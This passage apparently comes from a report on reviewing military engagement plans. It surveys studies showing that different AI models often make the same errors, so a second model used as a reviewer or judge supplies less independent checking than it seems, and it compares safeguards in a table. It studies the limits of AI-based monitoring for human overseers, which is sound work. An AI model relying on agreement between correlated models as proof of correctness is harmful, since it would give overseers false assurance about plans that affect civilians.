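
Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, tested AI review on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. One AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written the material. A fresh review by the same model and a review by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model.

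#### Models that make the same mistakes

More recent models are accurate but tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two AI responses, using 400 pairs for which people had already decided the answer. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

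The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges,

n_eff = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

which gives 1.41 for these three models. Three different companies built them, yet together they supply less than half as much independent information as three unrelated judges would.

When two reviewers have the same error rate, this correlation equals the degree of dependence in the nuclear engineers' formulas. The models' correlation of 56% is slightly above the level the engineers call high dependence. With an overall error rate of 8%, the second model would still be wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first was wrong. If that carried over to the five flawed plans in the example, a second model would catch only about two of them.

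Mixing strong and weak models made the panel more independent. Adding five smaller open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the smaller models were right only 66% of the time, and a majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

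Earlier studies also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on language puzzles and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. Human judges scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure.

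Two studies of related questions suggest that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. So three models that all predict an empty street at 02:40 may be little better than one.

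#### Where agreement between models helps

Agreement between models is more useful when a question has an answer they can work out. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were all wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Several of the shared errors came from following a common convention, such as giving an energy per mole when the question wanted it per gram. A second model may therefore be good at checking whether an aircraft can arrive by 02:40 or whether a coordinate falls in a river.

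A headquarters would probably learn more from disagreement between models than from a majority vote. On 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the right answer was often outvoted. If any disagreement sends the plan to a person, one correct model is enough to trigger a review. This also causes more false alarms, and the person needs a way to find out which model is right.

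Like a human reviewer, the second model needs sources outside the folder, and it should examine them without seeing the plan's label for the building. No published study appears to have measured how many errors a second model catches in real engagement plans.

### Which failure each structure addresses

| Structure | Failure it addresses | What it leaves unsolved | Known test with military participants |
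|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Copying the machine or a colleague | Errors in shared records | West Point cadets, but without a group that saw the AI's advice first |
| Different sources | Shared blind spots | Doubts that people keep to themselves | None |
| Dissenters, red teams and civilian-harm cells | Early agreement and fear of objecting | Missing evidence, unless the critics have their own sources | Teams exist, but with no published catch rates |
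| Planted errors | Loafing and lack of feedback | Kinds of error that nobody thinks to plant | None |
| Authority to stop, with crew training | Doubts that don't stop the plan | Errors that nobody notices | Military aviators receive the training, but no test on plan review |
| Limits on plans per reviewer | Haste and fatigue | Errors that extra time with the same file can't reveal | None |
| Second AI | Slips in calculation and consistency | Mistakes that both models make | None |
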